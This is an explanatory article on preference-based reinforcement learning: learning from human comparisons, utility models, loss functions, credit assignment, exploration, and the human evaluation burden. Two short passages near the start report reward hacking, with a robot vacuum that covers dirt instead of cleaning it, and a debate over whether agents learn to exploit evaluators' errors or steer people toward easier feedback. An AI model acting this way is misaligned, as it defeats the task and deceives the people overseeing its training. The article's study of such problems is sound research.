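# Preference-based reinforcement learning: a common framework and what its design choices cost in human judgement and computation

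## Learning from comparisons and its formal description

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a person's judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. For example, the person might watch two short runs of a simulated robot and pick the one that looks more like walking, and the program then adjusts the robot's behaviour towards that choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer must first write the goal as a numeric reward. Researchers turned to comparisons largely because good rewards are hard to write. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) judged that the field still had no coherent framework, and gave it a common formal description in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

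### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent, meaning a program that makes decisions, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes a state $s$ (for a robot, perhaps the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state, often with an element of chance, and returns a number, the reward $r(s,a)$. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses: $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. One run of the policy, a rollout, yields a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$, and the return of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

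$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Learning means finding a policy with the highest possible expected return. The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

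The designer has to express everything they want in $r$, which is difficult. In robot football, a corner kick is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, as Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) remark in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, but nobody can say by how much. Wirth and colleagues name four problems that account for most of the difficulty.

One problem is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. A robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt can simply cover the dirt up. Another problem is reward shaping. A reward given only at the goal provides no guidance on the way there, so designers add smaller rewards for progress, but it is easy to get the balance between guidance and goal wrong. A third problem is how to penalise outcomes that should be avoided whatever the benefit, such as the death of a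 patient in a cancer treatment problem. An infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite one. In the simulation that Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss, the penalty was −60. Leaving discounting aside, a treatment that raises the risk of death by one percentage point then lowers the expected reward by 0.6, so any benefit worth more than 0.6 justifies it. Probably no one intended that trade-off. Finally, a task may have several objectives, and a designer who does not know how to weigh them against each other has to try different weights and look at the resulting behaviour.

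Comparisons spare the person from choosing numbers, but they do not remove all four problems. Many algorithms fit a numeric score to the comparisons and then maximise it, so death can again receive a finite penalty, and Wirth and colleagues concede that the methods available at the time could not guarantee a bound on the worst case. Reward hacking can also return. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a debate over whether agents will learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or to steer people towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

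### The evaluation burden

The evaluator, the person who judges, now does work that a formula used to do. Her total effort, called the evaluation burden, covers the number of judgements, the time each one takes, its mental difficulty, the knowledge it requires, and how long she has to stay available. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a conceptual framework for human feedback, has a similar breakdown into cognitive load, time and level of knowledge. Researchers usually measure the load with questionnaires, most often the NASA-TLX, on which people rate how demanding a task was mentally, physically and in other respects. Response times can serve as a rough proxy.

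The evaluator's total time is the number of comparisons multiplied by the average time each one takes. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), a study of vibration feedback rather than of reinforcement learning, participants made 40 comparisons in 763 seconds on average, or about 19 seconds each with replays, which is tolerable for one session. But $m$ options make $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so the total grows quadratically if the evaluator has to see every pair. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which deals with assistive robots for people with paralysis, needed 153 comparisons for complete coverage.

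In the same robot study, participants took roughly two minutes longer to describe their wishes freely in speech or text than to complete a questionnaire, but reported less mental and physical demand, so difficulty does not simply follow time. Difficulty also depends on which pairs the evaluator sees. *CRED* (2026) compared three ways of choosing pairs of robot trajectories with 25 participants, and the median rating for how easy it was to choose ranged from 4.5 to 6 on a seven-point scale. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) contains a small comparison, across two studies, of preference queries and demonstrations given by moving the robot's arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations, with no evidence that the queries were mentally harder.

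Knowledge limits who can judge. Most people can tell whether a robot folded a towel properly, but few can tell which of two chess moves is stronger. Researchers most easily overlook people's availability. If training halts after every query until an answer arrives, twenty queries spread over ten hours of simulation may take up more of a person's day than two hundred in one sitting. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the agent does not wait for the human and the human need not be present continuously, conditions they consider essential to practical use.

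### The task without a reward

To state the task formally, Wirth and colleagues started from the Markov decision process without reward, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had introduced in 2004, and added comparisons. The result is the Markov decision process with preferences, a sextuple $(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, either of which may be discrete or continuous.
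- $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a trajectory starts in state $s$.
- $\delta(s'\mid s,a)$ is the transition model: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $\rho(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)$ is the probability that the evaluator, faced with the trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, prefers $\tau_1$.

Only $\rho$ is new. It is a probability because people make mistakes and change their minds. A value of 0.8 means that the evaluator would pick $\tau_1$ four times out of five if shown the same pair repeatedly. The discount factor is included mostly because standard reinforcement learning has one. Algorithms that learn a score for whole trajectories set it to 1 in practice, since evaluators are not expected to give less weight to the later part of a video.

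The agent never observes $\rho$ itself. What it has is a finite data set of answers drawn from it,

$$\zeta=\{\tau_{i1}\succ\tau_{i2}\}_{i=1\ldots N},$$

where the first trajectory in each pair is the preferred one and the second is "dominated". Wirth and colleagues regard obtaining a representative $\zeta$ as a key problem of the field. They also list two common simplifications. Many algorithms ignore the noise in the answers, and many assume that preferences are strict, so that the evaluator always favours one side.

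### Many comparisons, one objective

What should a policy do with $\zeta$? The basic idea is that it should make preferred trajectories more probable than dominated ones. The probability that policy $\pi$ produces a given trajectory is

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\delta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

and the policy satisfies the comparison $\tau_1\succ\tau_2$ if $\Pr_\pi(\tau_1)>\Pr_\pi(\tau_2)$. A vanishingly small difference would pass that test, so the framework attaches a loss to each comparison, for instance

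$$L(\pi,\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=-\bigl(\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau_1)-\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau_2)\bigr),$$

which falls as the gap widens.

The agent controls only the factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ in that product. The environment determines the factors $\delta$, which can make a comparison impossible to satisfy. Suppose a robot always starts beside a ditch, and a jump lands it on the far bank with probability 0.1 and in the ditch with probability 0.9. The evaluator prefers the far bank. Both trajectories begin with the same state and action, so if the robot jumps with probability $p$, their probabilities are $0.1p$ and $0.9p$. The loss is $0.8p$, which is minimized at $p=0$, when the robot never jumps. No policy satisfies the comparison. Whether never jumping is the right conclusion depends on how the evaluator feels about the robot staying put, which she was not asked about.

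With several comparisons there are several losses, and lowering one may raise another. The plainest cause is noise. Say two actions lead with certainty to $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and the evaluator prefers $\tau_1$ in seven answers out of ten and $\tau_2$ in the other three. No policy can satisfy both groups of answers. Formally the policy faces a vector of losses, and in general there will be many Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies for which no change lowers one loss without raising another. To single one out, Wirth and colleagues take a weighted sum:

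$$L(\pi,\zeta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,L(\pi,\zeta_i)$$

With equal weights, the majority wins here, and the best policy always produces $\tau_1$. If each of the three dissenting answers had weight 3, their total weight would be 9 against 7, and the best policy would always produce $\tau_2$.

Consistent answers can also produce competing losses. For example, if $\tau_1\succ\tau_2$ and $\tau_2\succ\tau_3$, making $\tau_2$ less likely lowers the loss for the first comparison but raises it for the second. When the two losses are weighted equally, the $\tau_2$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $-\Pr_\pi(\tau_1)+\Pr_\pi(\tau_3)$. If the agent can choose freely among the three trajectories, the best policy always produces $\tau_1$. Strictly speaking, this policy doesn't satisfy the second comparison, because $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ both have probability zero. This is harmless because the aim is to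 produce the trajectories that no other trajectory beats, not to satisfy as many comparisons as possible.

For this reason, Wirth and colleagues would give the most weight to comparisons among the best trajectories or, where avoiding accidents matters more, to those involving dangerous ones. All the algorithms they reviewed weighted comparisons equally, but concentrated their queries on trajectories ranked near the top, which has a similar effect.

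### When every pair has an answer and no score fits

Many algorithms learn a utility function $U$ instead of minimising this objective directly. $U$ is a numeric score with $U(\tau_1)>U(\tau_2)$ whenever the evaluator prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, and the algorithms then look for a policy with a high expected score. Wirth and colleagues write that strict preference implies a total order, because exactly one of $\tau_1\succ\tau_2$ and $\tau_2\succ\tau_1$ holds for every pair, and that a scalar utility always exists if there are no incomparable pairs.

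A score that reproduces the evaluator's preferences also requires transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If an evaluator strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, she has decided every pair, but a score would need $U(A)>U(B)>U(C)>U(A)$, which is impossible. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, therefore state totality and transitivity as separate requirements. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that transitivity is necessary and sufficient for a reward model to reproduce a set of preferences. With equal weights, the three losses from such a cycle also add up to zero for every policy, so the weighted sum gives no basis for choosing between policies.

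One careful person may seldom give preferences that form a cycle, but a group easily can, even if each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three evaluators rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, and it matters wherever researchers pool answers from many people. Instead of scoring each option, researchers can learn a preference model that predicts the winner of each pair directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes such models as able to capture cycles, but as needing a number of evaluations that grows with $K^2$ to rank $K$ candidates.

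Scores can fail to represent preferences even when the ranking is consistent. If an algorithm reads the strength of a preference as the difference between two scores, those differences must sum to 0 around any loop. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by only 1. The ranking is consistent, but going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no scores can reproduce those strengths. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this cycle sum to measure how far pooled preferences are from fitting any reward.

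When outcomes depend on chance, a policy amounts to a gamble over trajectories, and preferences must meet further conditions. Colaço Carr and colleagues restate a classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for this setting. Preferences over such gambles correspond to expected total reward exactly when they are total, transitive, and satisfy two more conditions. Mixing two gambles with the same third one must leave their order unchanged (convexity), and if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (interpolation). Their counterexample is a general form of the cancer problem. It ranks all plans with no chance of a particular disaster by expected utility, places every plan with any chance of it below those, and orders the risky plans by how likely the disaster is. This ranking is total and transitive, but no reward function expresses it, because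 a reward function gives the disaster a finite penalty, which makes a small enough risk worth taking. A best policy still exists, so the "at any cost" goal is coherent.

Cycles can also appear among policies when the evaluator ranks trajectories without error. Wirth and Fürnkranz noted in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), a preliminary survey, that the natural rule of preferring the policy that more often produces the better trajectory is not transitive. For example, if nine trajectories are numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), three policies could each produce one of three trajectories with equal probability. The first policy produces 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. Similarly, Xu, Wang and colleagues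 showed in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) that a unique optimal policy may not exist when preferences over trajectories are deterministic. Comparing policies by expected utility removes the cycle, but it requires knowing how much better one trajectory is than another. If each trajectory's score equals its number, all three policies average 5 and tie. If the top score rises from 9 to 12, the first policy wins, although the order of the trajectories has not changed.

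### Incomparable pairs

So far the evaluator has always had an answer. Sometimes she has none. One treatment may shrink a tumour further while another leaves the patient less ill, and a doctor may decline to rank them. Fürnkranz and colleagues separate this from indifference. Two trajectories are indifferent if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. An evaluator who was indifferent will now prefer the improved option, while one who found the two incomparable may be as stuck as before. (The notation in the 2017 survey blurs the two cases, because it defines indifference as the absence of a strict preference either way.)

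When some pairs are incomparable, the preferences form only a partial order, and there may be a set of undominated policies instead of a single best one. Wirth and colleagues found no utility-based method that could return such a set. The one approach they credit with handling incomparability, by Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues, sets $\rho$ to 0.5 for the pair, which treats it as indifference. An interface with only two buttons is cruder still, because the evaluator has to press one and her answer is recorded in $\zeta$ like any other preference.

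### The learning loop

An algorithm begins with trajectories from a stored collection or from rollouts of an initial policy. It selects a pair as a query, normally with the same starting state, since otherwise the evaluator's choice might reflect a more favourable start rather than better behaviour. It adds her answer to $\zeta$ and updates what it learns from the comparisons, which may be the policy itself, a preference model or a utility function. If it learns a preference model or a utility function, it then computes a new policy from that model, often with a standard reinforcement learning method. Rollouts of the new policy supply fresh trajectories, and the cycle repeats. An algorithm can also make a single pass over a fixed data set, but then it cannot ask the evaluator about behaviour missing from the data.

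Repetition is needed because early rollouts are usually poor, and comparing two bad attempts reveals little about what a good one looks like. Information about preferences comes only from pairs that the evaluator has seen, so the algorithm has to explore both the environment, to find out what is possible, and her preferences, to find out what is wanted. A simulator can often produce trajectories unattended and with little computation, while each comparison takes up a person's time, so it makes sense to generate many more trajectories than anyone will judge. Wirth and colleagues complain that many algorithms did not account for this difference.

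### Where the framework and its names come from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two groups who introduced the setting independently in 2011. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag learned rankings of whole policies. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, learned rankings of the actions available in each state, arguing that a comparison between two actions is easier to obtain than proof that one action is the best. In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues extended that work into a formal framework. They started from preferences over trajectories, which could be partial, and derived preferences over policies, states and actions from them.

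A year later, Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote that the field had no common definition of preferences. Their own definition was a quintuple of states, actions, transition model, policies and a preference relation. The 2017 sextuple drops the set of policies, adds the starting distribution and the discount factor, and replaces the fixed relation with the probability $\rho$, which allows for an evaluator who makes mistakes.

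The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came into use around 2021 and 2022 with work on language models, and at first it meant the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, which many now cite as a founding work of RLHF, used the older name. Usage has since become inconsistent. Some writers reserve "preference-based" for methods that learn a policy directly, without a reward model, though the 2017 survey covers both. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the wider category, which also includes ratings, corrections and other kinds of feedback, and preference-based reinforcement learning as the part that relies on relative judgements. For the most common case, in which a person compares two trajectories or segments, they keep the older formal task, a Markov decision process with comparisons in place of a reward function.

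## The design choices and what each asks of people and computers

Two algorithms can run the same learning loop and still differ greatly in how much evaluator time and simulation they use. Wirth and colleagues trace such differences to a few design choices. The abstract of their survey lists four: the type of feedback, the representation the algorithm learns, the optimisation problem, and how the algorithm explores. The body has separate sections on two more, credit assignment (working out which steps caused a judgement) and the transition model. The choices are linked; for example, an algorithm that learns from comparisons of states usually needs a transition model as well.

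### Judging actions, states or trajectories

An action preference, written $a_1 \succ_s a_2$, is a judgement that action $a_1$ is better than action $a_2$ in state $s$. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two corridors. The left leads straight towards its destination but ends at a locked door, and the right is a detour. An evaluator who judges only the next step will choose left. To give a useful answer, she has to know about the door and how the robot will behave after the turn, since the detour is better only if the robot can follow it.

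Short-term judgements are hard to use because each is valid only in its own state, and even a collection of them doesn't show whether a good step in one state makes up for a bad step in another. Long-term judgements require very little computation. If the evaluator has already taken every consequence into account, the best policy picks the preferred action in each state, and the algorithm only has to generalise to states she has not judged. But she then has to foresee all those consequences herself. Fürnkranz and colleagues reduced that demand by letting a given policy take over after each action, so that the evaluator can compare sample outcomes instead of imagined ones. This requires extra rollouts for every action in every sampled state.

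A state preference $s_1 \succ s_2$ means that some action available in $s_1$ is better than every action available in $s_2$. Wirth and colleagues consider judging states slightly less demanding than comparing actions, but the evaluator still has to predict how things will go from each state. If the preferences are short-term, knowing that state A is better than state B also doesn't settle whether it is better to pass through A once or to spend ten steps in B. Turning state preferences into behaviour also requires a transition model to determine which actions lead to the better states.

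With a trajectory preference, the evaluator sees what actually happened. She can judge the movement as a whole, such as whether it was smooth or jerky, or look for particular states that she knows to be good. Wirth and colleagues call this type "arguably the least demanding" for her, and it is also the most widely used. It is harder for the algorithm, which has to work out which of many steps made the difference. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth's 2017 dissertation, shows this trade-off in a diagram of expert knowledge against computational complexity. Action preferences need the most knowledge and the least computation, trajectory preferences need the reverse, and state preferences lie in between.

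The survey gives reasons for this ordering but no measurements. The closest experiment, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), tested 144 people online, half of them on a task that involved landing a simulated lunar lander between two flags. Each person in this half flew the lander with the keyboard, gave single videos a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, and marked the best portion of a video with a slider. Choosing between two videos took significantly longer than flying the lander or rating one video, presumably in part because there were two videos to watch, and participants were less confident in their answers. They also found choosing mentally harder than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although they liked it better, ranking it second only to flying. Nobody judged single actions or states, so the survey's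 ordering remains untested, but the study does show that comparing trajectories can be more demanding than other kinds of feedback.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes yes-or-no ratings as fast and easy but low in information, so training needs more of them. Flying a lander with four keys is an unusually easy kind of demonstration, whereas *Asking Smarter Questions* found a higher overall workload for hand-guided demonstrations than for comparisons.

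*FARPLS* (2024), a labelling system for robot trajectories, began with a study of what people find hard about labelling. Participants did not know at first which criteria to apply, or how widely the trajectories varied on each one. They missed details in the videos, and some details, such as contact force, were not visible. Many lost focus because the work took so long.

Formally, trajectory preferences cover the other two types, provided that a trajectory may consist of a single step. The action preference $a_1 \succ_s a_2$ becomes $(s,a_1)\succ(s,a_2)$. The state preference $s_1\succ s_2$ becomes a set of comparisons,

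$$(s_1,\pi^*(s_1)) \succ (s_2,a_2)\quad\text{for every } a_2 \text{ available in } s_2,$$

where $\pi^*(s_1)$ is the best action in $s_1$. For states, the reduction is of little practical use. It refers to the optimal policy, which is what the algorithm is trying to find. It also compares trajectories with different starting states, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm for trajectory preferences that could handle those.

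### Shorter clips

Since 2017, many algorithms have used segments instead of whole trajectories. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, an update of the 2017 framework, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) say that segments reduce the evaluator's effort. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a long stretch of behaviour gives the evaluator context but makes credit assignment harder, while feedback on single steps is easy to learn from but tedious to give.

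Cutting a trajectory short also means that evaluators must again consider what would happen next. A three-second clip might show a car driving smoothly towards a wall. The sum of its rewards is high, because the crash comes after the clip ends, but few people would call it good driving. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that differences in regret predict people's choices between segments better than differences in summed reward. Regret here means how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones. This is a problem for the many algorithms built on the assumption that people add up rewards. Teaching evaluators to judge by a chosen rule can work, but *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a condition in which participants were taught to judge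 by regret and then had to learn a new task. Their choices did not shift towards regret, and their questionnaire answers suggested that the amount they had to learn had tired them.

*SP3O* (2026) analyses how long segments should be when an evaluator can watch a fixed number $N$ of time steps per policy update. With segments of length $L$, she can judge $N/(2L)$ pairs. If $N$ is 1,000, that is 500 pairs of single steps or 10 pairs of 50-step segments. Very short segments leave a constant error, because the evaluator has to guess what follows the last step and may guess wrongly. Longer segments reduce that error but leave fewer pairs, which makes the estimate noisier, so the best length balances the two. In the experiments of *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), longer segments usually improved learning, with effects that ranged from large to none. Those experiments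 used computer-generated labels, so nobody had to spend extra time watching the longer segments.

### What the algorithm learns

The most direct option is to learn the policy itself. The designer fixes its form, say a controller with twenty adjustable numbers, and the algorithm searches for settings that make preferred trajectories likely. One approach keeps a probability distribution over the settings and updates it after each answer from the evaluator. It treats a policy as good if its trajectories resemble the preferred ones, so the designer must supply a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define in many domains. Another approach ranks candidate policies by having the evaluator compare trajectories from each. This approach doesn't need a distance measure, but it uses answers inefficiently because a comparison between policies A and B cannot be reused for policy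 C.

In the survey, a preference model usually takes the form $C(a\succ a'\mid s)$, a prediction of whether the evaluator would prefer action $a$ to action $a'$ in state $s$. The algorithm can train a separate classifier for each pair of actions and let them vote:

$$k(s,a)=\sum_{a'\neq a} C(a\succ a'\mid s)$$

The policy then takes the action with the most votes. Four actions need 6 classifiers, and 20 need 190. Voting can produce a winner even when some of the predictions form a cycle, but it doesn't show how much better the winner is for the task. The training data must also consist of long-term judgements about actions, either from the evaluator or from rollouts.

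The advantage of learning a utility function $U(\tau)$, the numeric score introduced earlier, is that the algorithm can then use it to rate new trajectories without asking the evaluator. But any errors in $U$ carry over to the policy. Wirth and colleagues avoid the word "reward" for $U$ because the estimate may keep changing as answers come in, and because it doesn't have to match the evaluator's true criterion as long as it leads to the same best policy.

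Fitting a utility function to the comparisons is also different from finding a policy that satisfies them. In the earlier example of the robot beside a ditch, no policy could make the far bank more likely than the ditch, but a utility function can satisfy the same comparison by scoring the far bank 1 and the ditch 0. The environment's dynamics limit which outcomes a policy can reach, but not which scores a utility function can assign. For this reason, Wirth and colleagues consider the general relation between the two objectives unclear.

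### Fitting a utility function

Most of the algorithms in the 2017 survey use a linear utility function. The designer describes each trajectory by a list of features $\psi(\tau)$, and the algorithm learns a weight for each, so that $U(\tau)=\theta^{T}\psi(\tau)$. Suppose the features are whether a robot arm arrived at its target and how many jerks it made on the way. Trajectory 1 arrives with four jerks, so $\psi_1=(1,4)$. Trajectory 2 does not arrive and has one jerk, so $\psi_2=(0,1)$. The evaluator prefers trajectory 1. If the current weights are $\theta=(2,-0.5)$, trajectory 1 scores $2-2=0$ and trajectory 2 scores $-0.5$. The utility difference is

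$$d=\theta^{T}(\psi_1-\psi_2)=2\cdot 1-0.5\cdot 3=0.5.$$

A positive $d$ means that the weights agree with the evaluator. A loss function turns $d$ into a penalty for the algorithm to minimise, and three are common:

$$L_{0/1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d\le\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad L_{\text{hinge}}=\max(0,\,1-d)\qquad L_{\log}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-md}}$$

The fraction in the last formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and it gives the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers trajectory 1. With $m=1$ it equals

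$$\frac{e^{U(\tau_1)}}{e^{U(\tau_1)}+e^{U(\tau_2)}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The table shows how the losses compare, with $\varepsilon=0$ and $m=1$.

| Utility difference $d$ | Predicted probability | 0/1 loss | Hinge loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
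| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The 0/1 loss matches the evaluator's answer most literally, since it depends only on which trajectory scores higher. But it is flat almost everywhere, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives the optimiser no direction. It also penalises a narrow miss as much as a large one. The hinge loss has a slope until the preferred trajectory leads by 1, after which it is zero. The log loss never reaches zero, although the gain from a larger lead soon becomes tiny.

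Under the log loss, the size of the weights also reflects how consistently the evaluator answers. The weights are small if her answers are almost random and large if she rarely contradicts herself. For example, doubling $\theta$ to $(4,-1)$ leaves the ranking of all trajectories unchanged but raises $d$ to 1 and the predicted probability to 0.73.

With either the hinge loss or the log loss, one mistake about an easy pair can outweigh several careful answers about close ones. Suppose the evaluator presses the wrong button for an obvious pair, so that $d$ is −4. The hinge loss is then 5 and the log loss is 4.02, more than eight times the log loss of the comparison above.

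An algorithm can keep a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a single best $\theta$, multiplying its initial distribution by the predicted probability of each answer. The distribution shows which weights are still uncertain, which helps the algorithm choose the next query. Computing it often requires repeated random sampling, which Wirth and colleagues describe as computationally demanding. This adds no work for the evaluator, who may need to make fewer comparisons.

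Choosing the features also takes human work, though counts of comparisons seldom include it. If the designer leaves out a feature for jerky movement, a linear function can't learn to penalize it, however many comparisons the evaluator answers. Neural networks and kernel methods (which measure similarity to examples already seen) can fit non-linear functions and rely less on well-chosen features, but the learning problem is harder and may take more comparisons or more rollouts. A designer who knows the task well can therefore save the evaluator time.

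### Credit assignment

The evaluator preferred the jerky arrival to the smooth failure. To a person the reason is obvious, but the data do not contain it. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the log loss changes the weights by

$$0.1\,(1-0.62)\,(\psi_1-\psi_2)\approx 0.038\cdot(1,3),$$

which takes $\theta$ from $(2,-0.5)$ to about $(2.04,-0.39)$. The weight on arrival has gone up, as it should. But jerks now look less bad than before, and their weight has moved three times as far, because the preferred trajectory had three more of them. On this evidence alone, the evaluator might have liked the jerks.

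To correct this, she needs to see two trajectories that both arrive, one with a single jerk and the other with four. If she prefers the smoother one, the difference in features is $(0,-3)$, so only the weight on jerks changes. Another step of the same size brings it from −0.39 to about −0.46. With the hinge loss, the first comparison moves the weights to $(2.1,-0.2)$ and the second moves them to $(2.1,-0.5)$, which keeps the gain for arrival and restores the original penalty for jerks exactly.

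Real trajectories have hundreds of steps and often many features, so separating the causes takes a varied set of comparisons. Evaluators could instead point out the cause themselves. In the study by Koppol and colleagues, the closest method to this was marking the best part of a video. Participants took longer over it than over any other method, and rated it the hardest, the most frustrating and the least easy to use.

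Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of utility function by what each one scores. People and computers share the work of assigning credit differently in each case.

A value-based utility scores a state by how well things will go from there on if the agent behaves optimally. Algorithms learn it from long-term state preferences. Here the evaluator does the credit assignment, because she has already allowed for everything that follows when she calls one state better than another. The policy then only has to look one step ahead and choose the action with the highest value of

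$$\sum_{s'}\delta(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s').$$

That formula contains the transition model $\delta$. The scores also depend on what the agent can do later, which makes them hard to transfer. If the robot gets a weaker motor, the state "halfway up the ramp" may lose most of its value.

A return-based utility scores the whole trajectory, so nobody has to work out which steps were responsible for the result (the credit assignment problem). The algorithm tries policies, scores complete runs and keeps the policies that do well. This works for any trajectory feature, including ones that cannot be split into steps, such as the share of time spent in one part of a room. But a 200-step run yields only one number to learn from, and the approach usually depends on a short list of well-chosen features.

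A reward-based utility scores each step, and the score of a trajectory is the sum:

$$U(\tau)=\sum_t U(s_t,a_t)$$

In this case the learning algorithm does the credit assignment. The robot arm's utility function can be read as a set of scores for individual steps, since arrivals and jerks are both counts. The step that reaches the target adds 2 and each jerk subtracts 0.5. Standard reinforcement learning methods can then be used, because $U(s,a)$ has the form of an ordinary reward. The scores also transfer more easily, since the score for a jerk still applies after a change of motor.

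The method assumes that the evaluator's criterion has the Markov property, meaning that the value of a step depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the evaluator wants a robot to knock before it opens a door. If the state does not record whether the robot has knocked, no single score for opening the door can be right in both cases. The assumption is likely to fail whenever the evaluator knows more about the situation than the state records.

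When two trajectories pass through the same state, an algorithm can attribute part of the preference between them to the different actions taken there. This yields several action preferences from one comparison and reduces the number of queries needed, but the attributions are guesses and some will be wrong.

Recent results suggest that splitting a judgement into single steps loses a lot of information. *PAWS* (2026) measured how well policy updates based on whole segments and on single steps preserved the expert's ranking of behaviour, using 500 comparisons per simulated robot task. The average rank correlation was 0.22 for segments and 0.05 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement, so neither method preserved much of the ranking. Success rates also fell steadily as the segments used for the update shrank from 64 steps to 8.

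### Exploring two unknowns

The algorithm has to explore both the environment and the evaluator's preferences, and Wirth and colleagues sort the methods for doing so into four groups.

- *Undirected exploration* relies on randomness in the policy. Most algorithms use it and assume that random variation in behaviour will also turn up enough informative comparisons. It is simple and copes best with large problems.
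- *Directed exploration* adds an explicit rule that steers the agent towards behaviour about which the algorithm is uncertain. This usually works better when the policy has few parameters, but it scales badly.
- *Heterogeneous exploration* uses one strategy for the environment and a different one for the preferences. The queries can be very informative, but the algorithm may have to update its policy many times, with new rollouts each time, before it is ready for a single query.
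- *User-guided exploration* lets the evaluator pick out states for comparison or correct a trajectory herself. A knowledgeable person can save the algorithm a long search this way, but she has to spot what is missing and sometimes show how to do better.

Algorithms in theoretical work often explore optimistically, by searching for the policy that would be best under the most favourable assumptions compatible with the data. That search can be computationally intractable. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with randomised exploration, which is tractable and still has theoretical guarantees. They also collect trajectory pairs in batches and select the most informative ones. Batching lets several people answer at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the work per answer.

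### How many comparisons

Once there are trajectories, the algorithm has to choose which pairs to show the evaluator. If there are 20 trajectories and her answers are consistent and free of mistakes, comparing every pair takes $20\cdot 19/2=190$ comparisons. Sorting all 20 takes at least 62 in the worst case, because there are $20!\approx 2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders, each answer can at best halve the number that remain, and 61 halvings are not quite enough. Finding only the best one takes 19, since each of the others has to lose at least once. At about 19 seconds per comparison, the average in the vibration study described earlier, comparing every pair takes about an hour, sorting takes at least 20 minutes or so in the worst case, and finding the best takes about 6 minutes.

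Many algorithms compare each new trajectory with the best one so far. This requires nearly as few comparisons as the least demanding of these schemes, but it reveals little about how the poor trajectories rank among themselves.

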